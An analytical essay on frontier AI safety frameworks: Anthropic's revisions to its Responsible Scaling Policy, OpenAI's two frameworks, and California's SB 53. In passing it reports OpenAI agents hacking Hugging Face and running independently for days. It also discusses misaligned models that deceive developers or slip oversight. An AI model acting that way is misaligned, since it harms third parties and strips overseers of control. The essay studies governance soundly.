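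Anthropic would run a full set of tests at least every three months, and sooner if a model's "effective compute" (processing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the company had to stop. The rule covered training as well as release, because a model that a company never releases can still be stolen or do damage inside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old safeguards as those required to keep risk at an acceptable level, backed by a commitment to pause.

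The duty to pause did not depend on what rivals did. But Anthropic had warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped come up with the idea of such policies, takes significant responsibility for the later change.

Anthropic could amend the policy without anyone else's consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The trust's agreement isn't required. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed.

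The Responsible Scaling Officer, who in February 2026 was co-founder and chief scientist Jared Kaplan, also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. So the same person can interpret a rule, apply it to a model and propose replacing it, although the board must approve any replacement.

### Eight versions in under three years

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, with marked-up comparisons for many of the revisions. It had issued eight versions by the end of May 2026. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of whether each version tightened or loosened the constraints on the company.

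| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Thresholds, safeguards and the pause rule | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; one threshold becomes a "checkpoint"; new threshold for AI research ability | Somewhat looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Slightly tighter |
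| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause rule removed; safety roadmaps and risk reports added | Much looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic "free" to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
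| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Depends on how Anthropic applies it |

The 2024 revision followed a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic found four small lapses. For example, it had finished its latest tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic addressed three of the four lapses partly by changing the policy's text. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter deadline led to rushed and worse tests. This looks like an honest correction, because Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and its reason for the extension would hold even if the deadline had been easy to meet.

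More consequentially, Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would show that a model was still far from a threshold. Previously, Anthropic specified its tests in advance and the board approved them. Now it would make an argument using whatever evidence seemed best. It had a good reason, since a test written a year ago may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. But outsiders can check a result against a fixed test much more easily than they can check an argument, and the change gave the company more discretion over whether the pause rule applied.

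### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Eight days earlier, it had changed one footnote, which narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve.

The older footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled employee who steals the weights for money, or a less skilled one whom a government has recruited or blackmailed.

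Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision. The change was short, but it concerned employees, who are among the people best placed to steal a model. However, defending against your own engineers is much harder than defending against outsiders, and the original standard may have been too demanding. In October 2024, Anthropic had also described plans for controls on insiders, such as requiring several people to authorise access to weights, and the amendment didn't require it to abandon them.

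The timing is still hard to defend. If Anthropic could not meet the old standard on 22 May, the policy would have required it to hold Opus 4 back until it could. If it could meet the standard, it had little reason to rush the change. Outsiders cannot tell which was true. Anthropic did publish the amendment with a marked-up comparison, so anyone could see what had changed.

### What replaced the pause

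Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding standards are now mostly recommendations. For example, if an AI system can dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its models systematically for hidden goals, all of which a company can do without reaching the recommended level of safety.

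The plan has two new documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other protections, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must assess the dangers of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

An appendix still includes a promise to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix describes three situations.

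- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

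The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is also the situation most likely to arise. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With a gap that small, Anthropic could seldom be sure that no competitor would "soon" catch up.

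The company also decides whether a model counts as highly capable. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold differs from METR's measure because it uses an older baseline and counts AI capabilities as a whole, but the estimate suggests that Anthropic will soon have to make difficult decisions about the threshold.

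Version 3.0 also has real strengths. Most staff can read the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns, whereas OpenAI's departing staff once risked their equity by criticising the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. (Oddly, this gives the trust more power over a single report than over a rewrite of the whole policy, on which it is only consulted.)

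These measures make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem. But an employee who sees that safeguards are inadequate can no longer point to a general rule that requires Anthropic to stop.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Version 3.2 partly addressed this limitation by letting the trust request a review.

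On 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching its ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were real steps, though launching a project is much easier than solving the problem it addresses. The same day, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, and the 2023 policy had been valuable because it committed Anthropic to pausing under certain conditions.

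### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

Kaplan told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but neither had happened. Without either, the company argues, a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced systems. Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, "I don't think we'd have any real credibility to talk about risks at all."

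The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. Suppose four companies sell models that are equally good at helping a novice make a pathogen. If one company withdraws its model, the novice uses another, so the pause achieves almost nothing. But each model also adds risks of its own, such as escaping its developer's control. If each of the four companies independently ran a 2% risk of such a disaster, the combined risk would be about 7.8%. A pause by one company would cut it to about 5.9%, which is worthwhile even if the other three continue. The benefit shrinks if the pause drives customers and researchers to a more reckless company, as Anthropic fears.

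Kaplan's point about credibility also assumes that a pause would be long. The old rule required a pause only until the safeguards were ready, and a company that stops for two months doesn't become irrelevant. But security that could withstand the best state hackers might take years, which would make Kaplan's worry more serious. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), adds that Anthropic's presence at the frontier pushes its rivals to go faster, and that Amodei admits a company can still set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have influence, but it doesn't have to lead.

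Karnofsky's main argument, as Transformer summarises it, is that the old commitments created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, without much safety benefit. Under a hard pause rule, a researcher who concludes that a model has crossed a threshold may set the company back months and cost it a lot of money. Because the evidence is usually ambiguous, researchers can avoid that conclusion without lying, by resolving each doubtful point in the convenient direction. They have less reason to do so if the finding leads to a frank paragraph in a Risk Report instead of a pause.

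This seems to me the best argument for the change, partly because it is embarrassing for an insider to make. But if a company can't be trusted to measure its own models when the result would cost it money, that is at least as good a reason to have someone else measure them. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic and could in principle decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead kept control of the measurement and removed most of the consequences. Anthropic might reply that no outside body was ready for this role in February 2026, and the policy does describe outside review as an experiment without established organisations or procedures.

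Karnofsky also argues that unrealistic goals hurt performance. He writes that a runner aiming for a personal record will get a faster time than one aiming for a world record. That may well be true of security projects, where people have to decide what to build next. It is less convincing for a pause rule, which is meant for when the company has failed to reach its goal.

### Whether "cannot" means "will not"

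In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Shakeel Hashim calls this a word game in Transformer and thinks "will not" would be more accurate.

He is right about that sentence. Elsewhere in the policy, "cannot" is the correct word, because neither Anthropic nor anyone else can guarantee that safeguards will defeat attackers who keep adapting. But the pause rule never needed such a guarantee. It required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell short, which is within a company's power, and Anthropic had been committed to doing so for 29 months. Anthropic seems to mean that it *should not* make the commitment alone, which is a respectable but debatable position.

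Karnofsky is more direct about the retreat. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The concession matters because the warning about rivals did not make the original promise conditional. If Anthropic had meant that it would pause only if others did, it could have written that in 2023, though the policy would then have impressed far fewer people.

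Critics also say that Anthropic removed the rule just as it was starting to constrain the company. The timing gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not yet reached one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

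But crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it was already publishing reports on much the same subject. In version 3.0, it maintains that the situation it fears, having to stop while others move ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So there is no good evidence that the rule was about to stop a particular model. The evidence better supports the milder charge that Anthropic saw a burdensome obligation approaching and removed it before it applied.

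Anthropic was open about dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had taught it about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and Karnofsky published his own reasons the same day. OpenAI offered much less explanation when it reinterpreted its Superalignment pledge. But Anthropic's openness doesn't make up for the loss of the pause, which the new policy's roadmaps and reports don't replace.

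### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic still delayed or suspended some of its work over the rest of 2026, despite having dropped the promise to pause. It held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a good part of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after the Claude intrusions came to light, Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

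In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

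Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

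With these decisions, Anthropic slowed down several times, which counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that the company dropped its promise so that it would never have to slow down. The November delay was even meant to do what the old rule would have done, which was to let protections against theft and misbehaviour catch up before the next model. Anthropic was under competitive pressure, had just listed on the stock market, and could have said nothing.

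The cost of the delays is much harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a field where rivals are so close together, and wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released updated versions of its two top models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. But there is no sign that investors saw the delay as expensive.

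Outsiders also could not confirm the delay, because nobody had published the original start date and nobody outside Anthropic will see training begin unless the company lets them. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. This inference is reasonable, but it means that the best evidence for the delay is a document Anthropic wrote to satisfy securities law.

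The bigger limitation is that Anthropic chose when to start each of these pauses and what to suspend, and it can choose when to resume. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Under the 2023 policy, an employee or a journalist could have argued that Anthropic was obliged to stop, whereas now they can only urge it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's willingness in 2026 is decent evidence about its current leaders, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if a pause threatened its survival or if other people were in charge.

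In the essay, Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he makes a small new promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's own beliefs, whereas the 2023 policy at least named the capabilities to look for and the safeguards that had to be in place. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would come to realise that Anthropic could not build AI safely, or why he would then stop.

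### The old rule as a law

Amodei's proposals for legislation now include a rule that would stop a company from training or releasing a model above a given level of capability unless its protections had improved to match, WPXI reports. The rule has much the same structure as the one Anthropic adopted in its 2023 RSP and later gave up, except that the government would enforce it.

The proposal is consistent with Kaplan's argument. If the problem with a pause is that rivals continue, a law that binds all of them solves it, at least within one country. The same logic may explain why Amodei would require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, while Anthropic on its own waits 14 days. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His view is worth taking seriously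 because he heads the company that went furthest with self-regulation.

Others think Amodei still asks for far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate.

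The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make very advanced AI safe. If it takes a year or two of careful work, a series of short delays might be enough, and Anthropic's flexible approach looks sensible. If it takes a decade, a six-week delay hardly matters, and the old RSP would not have mattered much either unless other companies had adopted it.

### Looser wording at other companies

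Anthropic's frameworks are not unusually weak, although they attract the most attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, which had not yet dropped its pause rule, scored highest at 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

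Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They stress the importance of change logs, because without them outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic does well here, since anyone can read at least a short account of what it changed in May 2025 or February 2026.

Many frameworks contain few firm commitments that could be weakened. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Several also measure their risks relative to competitors, as Anthropic now does in part. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. If each company may relax its safeguards because a rival has, all of them can end up with weaker protections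 than any would have chosen alone.

The study measures documented commitments and cautions that these may not reflect what companies actually do. In 2026, for example, Anthropic repeatedly slowed down even though its policy changes gave it permission to go faster. Conversely, a company that ignored a strict framework but left the text unchanged would keep its score.

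## OpenAI's safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Until recently, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large AI developers that don't follow their published frameworks. Within weeks, campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In May, OpenAI published a second, looser framework to comply with SB 53. In September, it classified a model at a danger level for which its original framework still had no safeguards.

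### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented ones.

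| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
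| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level, and it must protect the model against theft while developing it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

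If the rule is read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building them. The separate rule about safeguards during development closes most of this gap. But OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is, and in April 2025 it had not written one. It had no Critical models then and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

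A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Management can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so management would find it hard to overrule the group without employees noticing.

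OpenAI can also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this.

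These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival's product gets more dangerous, because an attacker who can already get help elsewhere gains less from OpenAI. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful of the three because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

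### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the statute's text, which requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is defined as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

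The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

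Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is so narrow that if a model hacks another company without hurting anyone or doing catastrophic damage, the hack counts only if the model also deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The public will learn about incidents mainly through anonymised annual reports, due to begin on 1 January 2027.

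The law also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. If it retaliates, they can sue. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These provisions don't cover employees who talk to journalists, as the sources on OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

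A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments to the bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

### The incentive to promise less

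Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary lab from earlier, promises in its framework to have an outside auditor test every model, while a competitor promises only to "consider external input where appropriate". If both release a model without an audit, California can fine Larkspur but probably not the competitor. Larkspur then has a reason to copy the competitor's wording.

The fine alone wouldn't make much difference, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe this duty. Repeated violations could cost more, but a company would still accept a fine of this size to launch a major product. A lawsuit by the attorney general would hurt more, because the company might have to hand over internal documents and explain to customers why it broke its own safety rules. Only a company that has made fairly precise promises runs much risk of such a lawsuit.

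SB 53 makes it harder for a company to weaken an existing framework quietly, because the company has to publish a justification and outsiders can compare the versions. It does much less about a framework that was vague from the start. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, described the law as requiring a company to adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

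The case for this approach is reasonable. Detailed rules would soon have become outdated, since nobody knew in 2025 which safeguards the models of 2027 would need, and SB 53 allows a company to improve its framework without waiting for the legislature. The drawback is that legislators let the companies that have to follow the rule decide how strict it is.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and might, for instance, deceive them or sabotage their research.

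The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI did not yet have the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now uses for SB 53, and Nolan reported that the commitments in the Preparedness Framework had become legally binding.

OpenAI had anticipated the argument. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

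The quoted phrase, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", does appear in the framework's table of requirements, but in the column for risks rather than those for capability thresholds or safeguards. OpenAI explains there that a highly autonomous model could get past the company's controls and undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Neither the threshold for High nor the list of safeguards mentions autonomy.

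OpenAI's reading has some logic. The risk column gives no other reason for misalignment safeguards, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways harm could happen. If a model can't act alone for long, the scenario in the risk column isn't plausible, and protecting against it may waste effort. OpenAI itself also raised the ambiguity on the day of release.

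But the text supports The Midas Project's reading better. The appendix cited in the disputed requirement lists several ways to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI therefore treated low autonomy as a way to meet the requirement, to be demonstrated with tests of long-range autonomy. On the company's later reading, the requirement never applies to a model with low autonomy, so OpenAI would have had little reason to list low autonomy as a way to meet it.

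The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy supports the same reading. It proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capability in any of the three categories. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to highly autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI could answer that the requirement would still add something, because the entry describes only a "potential response" and the cybersecurity row makes it a duty. The 2025 critique of the framework, written long before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

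Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The model failed every challenge in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks and could not complete three of the fifteen scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy.

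OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

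OpenAI had some protection in place because it had been monitoring its models' internal work for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave. However, the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework requires. To have complied, OpenAI therefore needed either its narrower reading to be correct or a convincing demonstration that the model lacked autonomy.

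OpenAI was reinterpreting its own rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. OpenAI may sincerely have meant the narrower rule in 2025. But SB 53 would have allowed a company that found an ambiguity before a release to change the text first and publish its reasons. OpenAI instead resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document announcing the model.

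It is less clear that OpenAI broke the law. The good-faith exemption applies only to statements, so it would not cover a failure to follow the framework. But the attorney general would have to persuade a court to reject the company's interpretation of its own document, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as one that "some have claimed" and mentioned no action by the state.

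OpenAI's defence did not help it for long. In July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had operated independently for days. That seems to count as long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

### A second framework for the regulators

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act.

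The Preparedness Framework remains in force. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. In the new document, OpenAI also says that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

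Two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, compared the documents in their September 2026 report for Not For Private Gain. They called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and listed four practices it leaves out.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI must halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
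| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and such testing is available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards | Makes recommendations on whether risks are acceptable, and may propose changes to the framework |
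| Internal deployment | Covers major new agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and Critical models during development | Covers mainly external deployment, and internal use "in some cases" |

The critics are right about the halt, which is the most important of the four. The highest cyber tier in the new framework has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the old one, but OpenAI doesn't promise to stop when a model reaches it. The new framework makes approval of "continued development" depend on acceptable risk, which implies that OpenAI would withhold approval if the risk were too high. But the company decides what is acceptable and doesn't specify what must happen to a model that fails.

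They overstate the difference on outside testing. In the old framework, "will" applies only after OpenAI has decided that it wants more testing, so replacing it with "may" weakens the commitment very little. The change to the advisory group's role is also smaller than it looks. The new framework doesn't assign the group the same decisions, but it refers readers to the old one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, and under the old one management makes the final decision.

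The critics have a stronger case on internal deployment than they make. They cite the old framework's rules for Critical models, but that framework also lists "significant agents deployed only internally" among the systems OpenAI must assess at any level. The new framework covers internal use only for "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 mentions that risk as one example but requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general. OpenAI could point to the passage on approving internal use, but its description may be narrower than SB 53 requires.

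The new framework also leaves out the requirement at issue in the February dispute. A model that can automate cyberattacks falls into the second of three tiers, for which OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" without mentioning misalignment. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project could no longer cite a specific sentence in the legally binding framework that required the missing safeguards.

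In other respects the new framework is broader. It covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it has separate risk tiers for loss of control. It adopts SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also sets out how OpenAI responds to safety incidents and requires the company to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days. "Watered-down" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI promises to do about dangerous models, but not the range of dangers it considers.

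This is a case of substitution, though the split has a possible benefit. If California could fine OpenAI for every departure from the Preparedness Framework, the company would have a reason to remove the halt clause and anything else that was hard to guarantee. With two documents, it can keep ambitious promises in one of them. OpenAI doesn't give this as its motive, and there is no direct evidence that it acted to escape liability. Whatever the motive, the rule that penalizes a company for breaking its framework probably doesn't cover the promise to halt.

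The Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force through the ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI claimed to be following it while knowing it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. That case would be harder to win than one for non-compliance, because a mistaken statement is lawful if OpenAI made it reasonably and in good faith.

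### Astra and the missing Critical safeguards

The Hugging Face attack raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. Johnston thought that "a plain reading" of the definition put the models at Critical, because they had spent a weekend trying different attacks and combining several previously unknown flaws. According to Nolan, he also thought this could be disputed, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether those in this attack were serious enough.

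That difficulty affects only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. This half has no severity requirement and fits the attack better, although OpenAI defines neither "novel" nor "hardened". The company did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the Critical standard, but said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

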